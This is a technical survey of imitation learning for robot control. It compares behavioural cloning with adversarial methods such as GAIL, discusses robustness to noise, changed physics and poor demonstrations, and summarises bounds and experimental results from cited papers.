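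Each occupancy corresponds to only one policy, because dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total weight of state $s$ gives $\pi(a\mid s)$. A policy that matches the expert's occupancy exactly therefore also matches its actions in every state the expert visits. Cloning and GAIL have the same ideal solution but rank imperfect ones differently.

A three-state example shows the difference. The first action leads permanently to one of two states. One gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other gives none, and the expert always chooses the first. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) uses a similar problem to prove that the quadratic growth of cloning's error is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose a policy chooses the wrong state 10% of the time. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first step accounts for 1% of the expert's occupancy, so the policy's average action error on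 the expert's states is only 0.1%, but it loses 10% of the return. Almost 10% of its occupancy is in a state that the expert never enters. This gives a discriminator that compares occupancies plenty of evidence of the failure, even though the cloning loss barely changes.

### Why practice teaches recovery

Suppose that during practice the robot in the peg task lets the part drift three millimetres to the left. No demonstration passes through that place, so $D$ rises there and the reward falls towards zero. Step 4 of the algorithm credits each action with its own reward and the discounted rewards that follow. Moving right leads back to expert-like states, where the reward recovers, while moving further left keeps the reward low. Over many rollouts the policy learns to move right, although no demonstration contains that correction.

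DAgger learns how to correct its course by asking the expert. Ho and Ermon point out that GAIL finds these corrections by random exploration. GAIL therefore doesn't need an expert available during training, but it needs far more rollouts than DAgger.

Practice also supplies information that the demonstrations lacked in the two worlds that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed. Those demonstrations had $x=0$, so they could not determine the policy's reaction $k$ to other values of $x$. If a small error in $x$ grows during practice, the policy's states soon become easy to distinguish from the expert's. Lower values of $k$ then earn more reward in world A, and higher values earn more in world B. The learner therefore no longer has to guess which world it is in, though it still needs a discriminator that can detect small values of $x$.

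A recovery learned this way covers only the states the policy visited during training. The policy strays often and in many directions early in training, and less later on. A strong shove in deployment can still push the robot into a state it never reached on its own. The simplest remedy is to include shoves in training.

### A linear bound and what it leaves out

Xu and colleagues turned the contrast between the two methods into bounds. If each step's reward is at most $r_{\max}$ in size, then

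$$\text{cloning: lost return} \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{act}}}, \qquad \text{GAIL: lost return} \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{occ}}}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{act}}$ is the average divergence between the policy's and the expert's action probabilities on the expert's states, and $\varepsilon_{\text{occ}}$ is the divergence between their occupancies. Cloning's bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, as in Ross and Bagnell's older analysis, while GAIL's grows linearly. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) separately derives the same contrast, assuming a well-trained GAIL discriminator, and gives explicit constants for both bounds. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and both divergences equal to 0.0001, its bounds on the loss in return are about 71 for cloning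 and 1.4 for GAIL, out of a possible 100.

That comparison overstates GAIL's advantage, because an equally small divergence is much harder to achieve in occupancy than in actions. In the three-state example, an action error of 0.1% produced an occupancy error of nearly 10%. The linear bound starts from an error that already includes the consequences of straying, so part of the improvement comes from measuring error differently. GAIL's real advantage is that its training lowers the error that determines the return, while a learner without practice can't measure that error.

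The proofs also assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that training has reduced the divergence. They don't show that alternating updates of two neural networks will reduce it. Xu and colleagues state that their result does not mean that GAIL is better overall.

The comparison also depends on the amount of data. For a deterministic expert that is among the candidate policies, their bound for cloning shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of recorded state-action pairs. The sampling error in their bound for GAIL shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, cloning has the smaller bound once $m$ exceeds the square of the effective horizon, which is 10,000 pairs for a horizon of 100. In their experiments on simulated locomotion, GAIL outperformed cloning at long horizons when both had three expert trajectories, and cloning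 became competitive when data was plentiful.

### Random physics favours cloning

A later analysis says more precisely which problems suit which method. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study an algorithm called MB-AIL, which learns a model of the physics during practice. In each round it does the following:

1. It runs the latest policy and adds the rollout to its data.
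2. It picks a reward function under which the expert's demonstrations score well and the policies so far score badly.
3. It keeps every model of the physics that explains the data almost as well as the best one.
4. It chooses the policy and the model from this set that together promise the highest reward.

The analysis is "second-order" because its bounds depend on $\sigma^2$, the variance of the total reward, and tighten as that variance falls. The table compares the number of demonstrations each method needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's return when the total reward lies between 0 and 1. It omits constants and logarithmic factors. The figures for cloning come from the analysis by Foster and colleagues.

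| Expert | Physics | Cloning | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\epsilon$ | $\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/\epsilon$ |
| Deterministic | Random | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\epsilon$ | $\sigma^2\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/\epsilon^2$ |
| Random | Either | $\sigma^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\epsilon^2$ | $\sigma^2\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/\epsilon^2$ |

Cloning searches among policies, $\Pi$, while MB-AIL searches among reward functions, $\mathcal R$. If the set of plausible rewards is much smaller than the set of plausible policies, adversarial imitation needs fewer demonstrations than cloning. If only one reward is possible, it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

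The second row is the exception. Li and colleagues conclude that cloning is preferable when the expert's policy is simple and deterministic while the physics are highly random and complex. A deterministic expert always takes the same action in a given state, so one example of it is enough. An adversarial learner has to match how often the expert ends up in each state, and must estimate those frequencies from demonstrations affected by chance. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and the largest possible variance, 0.25, the requirement for MB-AIL has an extra factor of 25. The set of rewards would have to be far smaller than the set of policies to offset this.

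Random pushes on a deterministic expert belong in this row if the log records the intended actions, because the pushes then act as randomness in the physics. According to this analysis, they increase the number of demonstrations that MB-AIL needs but not the number that cloning needs. These numbers are upper bounds, so a better adversarial method might avoid some of the extra demonstrations. Cloning's advantage also requires a policy that can match the expert's actions exactly, which is rarely possible when actions are continuous.

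Complex physics require more practice rollouts, because the number needed grows with the number of candidate models of the physics. But a learned model can make good use of the demonstrations. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure with many joints, MB-AIL learned from 64 expert trajectories and scored 5,816, compared with 5,885 for the expert and 1,614 for GAIL.

### When the score gives no direction

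Recovery depends on the reward rising as the policy gets closer to the expert's states, but far from those states it may not rise at all. The reward is $-\log D$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behavior came from the policy. It falls from 0.69 at $D=0.5$ to 0.105 at $D=0.9$, 0.010 at $D=0.99$ and 0.001 at $D=0.999$. A robot that has strayed far enough for $D$ to be close to 1 therefore receives almost no reward whichever way it moves, unless it gets all the way back. If the policy's states and the expert's don't overlap at all, the ideal discriminator outputs exactly 1 on everything the policy does, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum regardless of the size of the gap.

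A very flexible discriminator makes this worse when demonstrations are few. Ho and Ermon note that in a large environment, a finite dataset leaves out most of the expert's possible states and actions, and a policy that matched the data exactly could never visit the missing ones. A discriminator that is too simple also fails. If it can only output a constant, it can't distinguish any two policies, so a bad policy appears to match the expert perfectly.

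Xu and colleagues express this trade-off in their finite-data bound for GAIL, which multiplies the training and sampling errors by a factor $\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal D}$. The factor measures how much weight is needed to write the true reward as a combination of functions that the discriminator can represent. The bound applies only if such a combination exists. A richer discriminator lowers the factor but increases the sampling error.

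Researchers often control the discriminator with a *gradient penalty*, an extra training term that keeps its output from changing too steeply as its input changes. The discriminator's score then falls off gradually with distance from the expert's data, so the policy can raise its score by moving closer to that data. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in GAIL on simulated locomotion tasks, with an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. Moderate strengths such as 0.1 and 1 gave better policies than no penalty or a strength of 10. They ran each setting with three random seeds, so the evidence supports a moderate penalty but not a precise best value.

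### When the sensors are noisy

GAIL is normally trained on accurate observations, so it has no chance to learn how to act on inaccurate ones. *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness* (Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) found that GAIL policies are highly sensitive to sensor noise during deployment. The paper's remedy relies on *local Lipschitzness*, which means that small changes to a function's input, within some radius, change its output by no more than a fixed multiple of the input change.

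The first of two versions penalises the discriminator for reacting strongly to small shifts in the observation. For each state and action in the training data, the program takes ten gradient steps to search for the shift $\delta$, no larger than a set radius, that most changes the discriminator's output $D$. The average of $|D(s+\delta,a)-D(s,a)|$ is then added to the discriminator's loss. The second version penalises the policy for the largest change in its action probabilities that a small shift can cause.

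Why would a smoother discriminator lead to a steadier policy, when only the policy runs in deployment? Memarian and colleagues treat the discriminator's score as a reward that changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the state. They prove that the long-run value of an action then changes by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}\,L}{1-\gamma C}$$

per unit, where $N$ is the number of dimensions of the state and $C$ limits how much the effect of a small displacement on later rewards can grow per step. The result requires $\gamma C<1$. With $\gamma=0.99$, growth of 2% per step is already too much, so the theorem gives no assurance in physics that magnify small errors. It also concerns the value of an action rather than the choice of one. Two actions can have smoothly changing values and still swap places abruptly as the best choice.

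The tests used three simulated robots, Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. All learners trained for 15 million steps and were then tested with random noise of varying strength in every observation. In the main experiments, both smoothed versions kept higher returns under noise than plain GAIL and than GAIL trained with noise at whichever strength worked best. The policies that reacted least to small shifts were also the most robust to noise of about the same size. The results are published as curves rather than tables, so the size of the gain is hard to state exactly. In one experiment that limited the largest shift in any single dimension instead of the overall distance, smoothing the discriminator brought no improvement on HalfCheetah.

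The penalty on the policy would work without a discriminator, so it is not a strength specific to adversarial imitation. The penalty also can't recover information the sensor has lost. A smooth policy makes only a small mistake when the reading is slightly wrong, but in the peg task a small mistake may still cause it to miss the peg.

### When the physics change

A learner that practices under the wrong physics learns recoveries suited to that physics. In *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) trained GAIL with a gradient penalty under a single setting of gravity or mass, the same one used in the demonstrations. Its returns fell severely as the test setting moved away from the training setting.

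They then added demonstrations from experts under other settings but kept practice in the original environment. Robustness improved, though not enough. Their explanation is that a learner has to experience varied physics as well as see how experts handle them. Their method, RIME, therefore varies both. With two settings of gravity, for example 50% and 150% of normal, it works as follows:

1. A separate expert for each setting provides 50 trajectories.
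2. The policy practises under both settings.
3. Four discriminators compare the policy's behaviour under each setting with each expert's demonstrations.
4. At every step, the policy's reward is the lower of the two scores from the discriminators for the current setting, so it can't do well by imitating one expert and ignoring the other.

Chae and colleagues compared RIME with several methods that used the same demonstrations and practice environments. OMME also uses the worst case, but averages each score over the policy's behaviour before picking the lowest. GAIL-mixture pools all the data and uses a single discriminator. The table gives the mean return, then the lowest, across 21 gravity settings between 50% and 150% of normal, most of which were not used in training.

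| Method | Hopper, 2 training settings | Hopper, 3 training settings | Walker2d, 2 training settings | Walker2d, 3 training settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,887 / 2,332 | 3,164 / 2,316 | 4,577 / 4,261 | 5,197 / 4,821 |
| OMME | 2,020 / 1,354 | 2,879 / 2,261 | 4,467 / 3,869 | 5,107 / 4,485 |
| GAIL-mixture | 1,798 / 959 | 2,905 / 2,290 | 3,287 / 1,257 | 4,550 / 2,544 |

With two training settings, RIME has a large advantage over GAIL-mixture, especially in the lowest return. Adding a third setting, normal gravity, closed most of the gap on Hopper, where GAIL-mixture's lowest return more than doubled and came within 30 points of RIME's. On Walker2d, the gap in the lowest return remained wide. So varied training conditions account for much of the robustness, and the step-by-step worst case matters most when there are few conditions or the task is sensitive to them.

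Varied demonstrations can even harm a policy that gets no practice. On Hopper, the mean return of a policy cloned from all the experts fell from 1,130 to 799 when the third expert was added. This is probably because the experts act differently in the same state, and a policy that can't detect which gravity it is under learns a compromise that suits none of them.

Such disagreement is also a better argument for RIME than the one Chae and colleagues give, because there may be no single policy that can match the mixture of several experts' occupancies. They argue that occupancy matching fails across several environments because a mixture of occupancies no longer identifies one policy. However, the same policy acts in all of the environments, so dividing the mixture's weight on each state-action pair by its total weight on that state still recovers the policy.

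RIME needs an expert for each setting and a simulator whose physics the researcher can change. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* requires just one simulator, which can have the wrong friction or mass, and ten demonstrations that record only the expert's states. During training, an opponent network sometimes takes over and picks the action that hurts the policy most. Depending on the setting, it acts in anywhere from one step in a thousand to one in ten. In effect, the policy trains under a range of physics around the simulator's own, but only under changes that a different action could mimic.

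The joint friction or body mass in the simulator ranged from half to twice the real value. Policies trained against an opponent of suitable strength transferred to the correct physics better than those trained without one. An opponent that was too strong made the policy overcautious. The researchers picked the strength for each mismatch by running the finished policies in the deployment environment, so the method needs some access to that environment. Picking the best of several attempts could also have inflated the results, although a check on a simpler navigation task showed no such bias.

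### When practice is impossible

GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts from a known reward. Many real systems can't practice that much. It would be unsafe to let a car leave the road thousands of times, or a surgical robot cut in the wrong place, in order to learn, and a simulator good enough to replace real practice may not exist.

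*Distributionally robust* methods try to prepare a policy for changed physics using only the recordings. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, start from the problem

$$\min_\pi \max_{P\in\mathcal P}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_P}\big[\ell_\pi(s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal P$ is a set of possible physics around the one in the demonstrations, $d_P$ is the distribution of states that the expert would visit under physics $P$, and $\ell_\pi(s)$ is the difference between the policy's and the expert's actions in state $s$. The policy has to imitate well under whichever physics in the set makes imitation hardest.

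The learner has no data from the other physics it must prepare for, so BE-DROIL weights each recorded transition by how much more or less often it would occur in the worst case. Training alternates between finding the weights and cloning the expert with them. A *balance equation* keeps the weights consistent over time: apart from starts and discounting, the expert must enter each state as often as it leaves it. An earlier method, distributionally robust behaviour cloning (DRBC), lacks this rule, so it can prepare for combinations of states that no physics would produce.

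Agrawal and colleagues prove that if no transition probability distribution changes by more than $\rho'$, the expert's occupancy changes by at most $\rho'/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.99$, if the distributions change by at most 0.1% per step, the occupancy can change by up to 10%. At 1% per step, the bound reaches 1, the largest change possible, and so guarantees nothing. The bound is therefore useful only for small changes, unless the effective horizon is short.

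Weighting the demonstrations also can't add states that none of them visited, so it doesn't teach the recoveries that an adversarial learner finds in practice. It makes the policy more accurate in rare recorded states but less accurate in common ones. If the network can already reproduce every recorded action, weighting has little effect. The policy still learns to copy the original expert's action, which may be wrong under the new physics.

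Even so, the method helped in simulation. Agrawal and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations from normal physics, then changed gravity, joint stiffness, damping, friction or motor strength and measured each policy over 100 rollouts. Cloned policies deteriorated sharply on all four robots tested. BE-DROIL held up best on Hopper, Ant and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it did best when the joints became stiffer, but its returns fell more steeply than DRBC's as damping and friction increased. The researchers had tuned BE-DROIL only on Ant but DRBC on each robot, and they report that slightly retuning BE-DROIL closed most of that gap. Retuning for an unfamiliar robot, however, requires knowing which changes in physics to expect.

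## When do disturbances in the demonstrations harm the learner?

The methods described so far mostly treat the recordings as correct. Real recordings contain mistakes, and the kind of mistake often matters more than the number. A *zero-mean error* scatters the recorded actions around the expert's real one, too far left about as often as too far right. A *systematic error* shifts them in the same direction every time, as a badly calibrated sensor would. A *poor trajectory* is an accurate recording of someone doing the task badly.

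### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose the log holds $\tilde a=\pi_E(s)+n$, where the recording error $n$ has the average value $b$ in every state. If a policy trained with squared loss predicts $\mu(s)$, its expected loss in state $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \tilde a-\mu(s)\rVert^2=\lVert \pi_E(s)+b-\mu(s)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert n-b\rVert^2 .$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so the best prediction is $\pi_E(s)+b$. If the errors have zero mean, $b=0$ and the best prediction is still the expert's action. For example, if each recorded movement is off by 5 mm in a random direction, averaging 100 recordings of similar situations leaves an error of about 0.5 mm. But if the recordings systematically overshoot by 2 mm, the policy will also move 2 mm too far, however many demonstrations it gets.

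The averaging works only for errors in the action. Suppose the expert corrects every sideways offset in full, but the recorded offsets contain random sensor errors as large as the true offsets. The best straight-line fit to such data has half the true slope. A policy fitted this way would correct only half of each offset when deployed with an accurate sensor, and more data would not help.

Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, compared several kinds of error on FetchPick, a task in which a simulated arm lifts an object to a target. They corrupted 20% of the recorded states and, independently, 20% of the recorded actions. The last column shows results for cloning after their repair procedure, DMDR, described later in this section.

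| Error added to the corrupted entries | Success, plain cloning | Success after DMDR |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, centred on 0 | 44.4% | 90.5% |
| Uniform, centred on 0 | 74.8% | 72.0% |
| Gaussian, centred on +0.4 | 8.8% | 76.4% |
| Uniform, centred on +0.4 | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| Gaussian, half centred on +0.4 and half on −0.4 | 45.4% | 89.2% |
| Half Gaussian, half uniform, both centred on 0 | 17.8% | 82.2% |

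Errors centred on +0.4 cut the success rate to 8.8%, compared with 45.4% for errors of the same typical size split between +0.4 and −0.4. The theory doesn't explain why mixing Gaussian and uniform errors did more harm than either alone, since both average to zero.

Errors that average to zero can still bias the learner if they replace the expert's actions instead of scattering around them. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) replaced a share of the recorded actions with random choices of −1 or +1, the limits of the action range. With 15% of the actions replaced, the average recorded action is 85% of the expert's, so a policy trained with squared loss learns movements that are too weak. In their tests on simulated walking and running robots, plain behavioral cloning failed to reach the expert's level even when the dataset grew from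 5,000 to 80,000 state-action pairs.

Button presses can't be averaged, but a policy can pick the most common label instead. If 40% of labels are wrong and the mistakes fall evenly on the other three of four actions, the right action still has 60% of the labels and each wrong one about 13%, so with unlimited data this policy would be correct. *USN* (Yu, Han and Tsang, 2024) tested such errors on LunarLander, a simple landing game, with 50,000 recorded steps. The states came from an expert and only the labels were wrong, as they might be if amateurs labelled an expert's recordings. Cloning's average return fell from 176 with 10% wrong labels to −72 with 40%. When the mistakes depended on the state, as they would for an annotator who keeps misjudging the same situations, it fell from 189 to −160. The results varied widely across the five runs, but 50,000 steps were clearly not enough for the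 errors to cancel out.

### When the expert also carries out the wrong action

The calculation above assumes that the error exists only in the log. If the expert performs the wrong action, that action also changes every later state in the demonstration. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who takes a random wrong action with probability $\eta$ at each step, while the log records what the expert did. The learner has to perform as well as the expert would without the mistakes.

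If the expert errs with probability $\eta$ at each of $T$ steps, the number of demonstrations needed provably grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-T}$ in the worst case, even if the learner knows how often and in what way the expert errs. A demonstration contains no mistake with probability $(1-\eta)^T$, which is about one in 38,000 for a 10% error rate and 100 steps. If a single mistake makes the rest of a demonstration uninformative, the learner has to wait for a demonstration without mistakes. The horizon-free guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved for clean experts therefore doesn't hold in general for experts who make mistakes.

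The learner can avoid the exponential growth by asking the same error-prone expert about states that the learner reaches. It then no longer depends on the expert completing a whole rollout without a mistake, and the number of rounds needed grows at most with the square of the horizon. Logging the intended actions, as noise injection does, would also change the problem.

### Poor trajectories change the target

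Let $\alpha$ be the share of recorded steps that come from good demonstrators, with policy $\pi_E$, and let the rest come from poor ones, with policy $\pi_N$. Cloning with the log loss and unlimited data then learns

$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi_E(a\mid s)+\big(1-w(s)\big)\,\pi_N(a\mid s),\qquad w(s)=\frac{\alpha\, d_E(s)}{\alpha\, d_E(s)+(1-\alpha)\,d_N(s)},$$

where $d_E$ and $d_N$ are the distributions of states that the two groups visit. The weight $w(s)$ is the share of recordings in state $s$ that came from good demonstrators, and it can be far below $\alpha$. Suppose 80% of the recordings of the peg task are good. The good operators have the part off course in 1% of their steps and the poor ones in 20% of theirs. Then $w=0.008/(0.008+0.04)$, or one sixth. Poor operators supply five sixths of the examples in the very states where the policy most needs to learn a recovery.

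Squared loss also trains the policy to average the actions of good and poor operators. If the good ones pass an obstacle on the left and the poor ones on the right, the average leads straight into it. A policy that reproduces the whole range of recorded actions avoids this, but sometimes acts like a poor operator.

### Why practice doesn't reveal which demonstrations are poor

GAIL has the same ideal solution as cloning, so it aims at the same mixture. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, point out that matching the occupancy of the dataset reproduces the expert only if $\alpha=1$. The discriminator receives every demonstration as an example of expert behaviour, so the policy is rewarded for resembling all of them.

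Suppose a policy already behaves exactly like the good demonstrators, who supply a fraction $\alpha=0.6$ of the data, and that the good and poor demonstrators never do the same thing in the same state. On the policy's own behaviour, the ideal discriminator outputs $D=1/(1+0.6)=0.625$, which gives a reward $-\log D$ of 0.47. On the poor demonstrators' behaviour, which the policy never shows, it outputs 0, so the reward is unbounded. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the poor demonstrators' mistakes until it makes them as often as they occur in the data.

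With practice, the policy would encounter the part falling on the floor after such a mistake. But the reward does not mark a fallen part as bad, because the demonstrations contain fallen parts too. The policy learns through practice how to get back to recorded behaviour, which here includes failures. At the ideal solution, the policy's discounted return is $\alpha J_E+(1-\alpha)J_N$, where $J_E$ and $J_N$ are the returns of the two groups.

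GAIL also lacks the protection against zero-mean errors that squared loss gives behavioral cloning. The discriminator compares whole distributions, so it can distinguish a policy with steady actions from demonstrations with scattered ones. The policy can then raise its reward by scattering its actions too.

Practice can help a robot learn which demonstrated movements its body can perform. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) estimates this from the transitions that the learner experiences in practice, and reduces the influence of movements it estimates to be infeasible. This method doesn't identify poor demonstrators, because a feasible movement can still be a mistake.

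### RIL-Co

Tangkaratt and colleagues proposed an adversarial method, RIL-Co, that tries to find the poor data during training. It uses *co-pseudo-labelling*, in which two classifiers label data for each other:

1. The program splits the demonstrations into two halves and assigns a classifier to each.
2. The policy runs in the environment and adds its states and actions to a shared pool.
3. Each classifier scores a sample from its own half and selects the pairs that look least like expert behaviour.
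4. The other classifier trains on those pairs as examples of non-expert behaviour, together with the policy's own pairs. Its examples of expert behaviour come from its own half of the demonstrations.
5. The policy learns from a reward based on the first classifier's score.

Exchanging labels makes it less likely that a classifier will become ever more confident in its own mistakes. Both classifiers also use a *symmetric loss*, for which the losses of an example under its two possible labels always add up to the same constant. Tangkaratt and colleagues prove that wrong labels then multiply the difference between a good and a bad classifier by

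$$\alpha-\kappa(1-\lambda),$$

where $\kappa$ is the share of the policy's behaviour that is expert-like and $\lambda$ is the weight of the selected demonstrations among the non-expert examples. While this factor is positive, the best classifier for the contaminated data is also the best one for separating good behaviour from poor.

Without the selected demonstrations, $\lambda=0$ and the factor reaches zero when $\kappa=\alpha$, so learning stalls once the policy is as good as the average demonstration. RIL-Co sets $\lambda=0.5$, which keeps the factor positive all the way to $\kappa=1$ if more than half the data are good. The proof also assumes that everything the policy does is a blend of good and poor demonstrated behaviour. This is doubtful early in training, when a policy often does things that no demonstrator would.

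The tests used four simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Each dataset held 10,000 state-action pairs from a well-trained policy and up to 7,500 from five weaker versions of it. The nominal noise rates were 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, though the highest was actually 43%. Since the amount of good data stayed the same, any decline in performance came from the added poor data.

Cloning and the GAIL variants did worse as the noise rate rose, while RIL-Co did best at rates of 0.2 and above. With clean demonstrations, GAIL tended to do better than RIL-Co, perhaps because RIL-Co had to label some good data as poor. A GAIL variant that used the symmetric loss but not the exchanged labels also did worse than RIL-Co under noise, as the theory predicts. The scores appear only as curves, averaged over five runs.

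RIL-Co did not keep its advantage when the action labels were wrong. Yu and colleagues tested it on three Atari games alongside their own method, USN, which applies a correction to the examples with the highest loss. The demonstration was one full game, with 30% or 50% of its action labels replaced by other actions, spread evenly. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| Game | Wrong labels | GAIL | RIL-Co | GAIL with USN |
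|---|---|---|---|---|
| KungFuMaster | 30% | 3,873 | 10,529 | 11,337 |
| KungFuMaster | 50% | 8,944 | 10,474 | 14,888 |
| Q*bert | 30% | 7,776 | 3,583 | 11,972 |
| Q*bert | 50% | 6,555 | 484 | 13,481 |
| Hero | 30% | 12,963 | 428 | 13,350 |
| Hero | 50% | 11,314 | 881 | 13,250 |

RIL-Co beat plain GAIL on KungFuMaster, where results varied greatly between runs, but it collapsed on Hero. A single game may provide too little data to divide between two classifiers, and at 50% the good data are no longer a majority. The theory also concerns poor trajectories, whereas here the states were the expert's and only the action labels were wrong. That may be why plain GAIL held up so well on Hero. A policy that followed the wrong labels would soon reach states the expert never visited, and the discriminator could detect this despite the unreliable labels.

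### Robust Behavior Cloning

Liu and colleagues made cloning itself more robust, without any practice. Ordinary cloning minimises the average loss, which a few extreme examples can dominate. Robust Behavior Cloning uses a *median of means* instead. At each update it does the following:

1. It divides the data at random into small batches.
2. It calculates each batch's average loss, relative to that of a rival policy.
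3. It finds the batch with the median value and uses only that batch to update both policies. The main policy tries to lower the value and the rival tries to raise it.

If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data is corrupt, each batch may hold at most $1/(3\epsilon)$ examples. There are then at least three times as many batches as corrupt examples, so at least two thirds of the batches are clean, and the corrupt batches alone can't determine the median.

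Liu and colleagues define the problem for any corrupt share $\epsilon$ below one half, but the condition on batch size is stricter. At 20% corruption a batch can hold only one example, and above one third no batch size is small enough. The user also needs a rough estimate of $\epsilon$ to choose the batch size. The guarantee still includes an error term on the order of $\epsilon$ that more data doesn't remove.

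With 60,000 pairs and up to 20% of the actions corrupted, the method nearly matched the expert in tests on the same four types of robot, while plain cloning failed. The corrupted actions were random and unrelated to the state. Poor demonstrators make more consistent mistakes, so the tests don't show whether the method can handle them.

### Repairing the recordings

Throwing out a damaged recording also throws out whatever was right in it. DMDR repairs damaged entries with diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise step by step:

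1. It looks for unusual states and actions separately, by checking whether each one has fewer close neighbours than the entries around it. It trusts the more typical half of the states and the more typical half of the actions.
2. It trains two diffusion models on the pairs in which both entries are trusted. One reconstructs a state from its action, and the other an action from its state.
3. Where only one entry of a pair is suspect, another network estimates how noisy it is. DMDR keeps it if the noise is slight and otherwise repairs it with the matching diffusion model.
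4. It discards pairs in which both entries are suspect, and a policy learns from the rest.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method with zero-mean Gaussian errors on three other tasks. Cloning's success rate rose from 68% to 80% when pushing an object and from 46% to 52% when turning a block in a robot hand. On a simulated walker, the average return rose from 4,457 to 5,066. The gains on the block-turning and walker tasks are small compared with the variation between runs.

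Repairing the recordings helped policies that model the whole distribution of actions more. On FetchPick, a diffusion policy succeeded in 26% of trials when trained on the noisy recordings and in 97% when trained on the repaired ones. Ordinary cloning beat the diffusion policy on the noisy data, probably because squared loss averages out some of the noise that a diffusion policy learns to reproduce.

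DMDR's success rate depends heavily on how much of the data it treats as clean. On FetchPick the rate was 54% when it treated 90% of the entries as clean, 91% at 50%, and 33% at 40%. Too large a share lets noise into the diffusion models, and too small a share leaves them with few examples. A strict filter may also remove rare but essential moments, such as the grasp. The search for unusual entries depends on neighbours, so it works badly when errors are spread evenly over the whole range, which explains why DMDR brought no improvement under zero-mean uniform noise. The search also can't detect a poor demonstrator whose recordings are accurate. If many novices share a bad habit, their actions have plenty of neighbours and look normal.

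### Telling good demonstrations from poor ones

If half of a dataset shows one way of acting and half another, it is impossible to tell from the data alone which is better. One can assume that the majority is right, but the data can't confirm this. Newer work mostly replaces that assumption with some other source of information about the quality of the demonstrations.

A simple alternative is to select demonstrations by visible signs of skill. *Learning from the Best* (2026) ranks demonstrations by how smooth the movements are. On Transport, a simulated two-arm task, a policy trained on the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations did 16% better than one trained on all of them. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) instead scores demonstrations by mutual information, which measures how much the states and actions reveal about each other. Such signs can mislead, since a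 confident operator can move smoothly towards the wrong place. *CUPID* (2025) reports that selecting data by intuitive measures of quality sometimes gave worse policies than selecting at random.

*CUPID* trains a policy by cloning, runs it, and estimates how much each demonstration raised or lowered the policy's return. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) does something similar for each state and action, but measures the effect on only the most relevant example from a validation set, because adding up effects over the whole set gave unstable estimates. Judging demonstrations by results comes closest to what matters in deployment, but *CUPID* needs rollouts and a way to score them.

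Selection can also apply to parts of a demonstration. *Grana* (2026) estimates task progress 30 times a second and gives each recorded action a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0 in the cloning loss, depending on how much progress followed. Giving zero weight to steps that reverse progress could remove useful recoveries, such as when an operator backs away from a jammed part to try again. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) takes its weights from a model that learns from retries, and aims to suppress only the short stretches that contain mistakes.

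Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ambient Diffusion Policy* that filtering out poor data is wasteful, and that giving it a lower weight still biases the policy. When a diffusion policy generates actions, the early, very noisy stages settle the overall plan and the late stages settle the fine movements. They can therefore use demonstrations from an unsteady operator who has the right plan for the early stages only, and a precise recording of the wrong task for the late stages only.

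On two real-robot tasks with a large mixed dataset, Wei and colleagues' method did up to 33% better than training on all the data with adjusted weights. The method needs a set of demonstrations that the user already trusts. They also found that adding jerky demonstrations improved their policies, whereas *Learning from the Best* improved its policies by leaving them out. The two results are compatible if jerky recordings contain good plans that ordinary training can't separate from the bad movements.

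*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents LEOS-IL, a method that needs neither a trusted set nor a good majority. It does require a record of who gave each demonstration, and the demonstrators must differ in skill. Suppose 80% of Anna's actions and 20% of Ben's are good, and both recorded the same number of actions. A good action is then four times as likely to come from Anna as from Ben, and a poor one is four times as likely to come from Ben. A classifier trained to predict the demonstrator therefore also learns to separate the two kinds of action. This doesn't show which kind is good, because the same data would arise if Ben were the skilled one. Asking an expert about a single example can settle that.

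LEOS-IL then trains a policy in the environment, using the estimated quality of each action as the reward. In simulation it performed about as well as methods trained only on the good data, even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were good. It is based on a model in which all demonstrators share one good and one poor way of acting and differ only in how often they use each. This assumption fails if Anna drops the part and Ben jams it, because a classifier can then tell them apart by their mistakes, which doesn't help identify which of their other actions are good.

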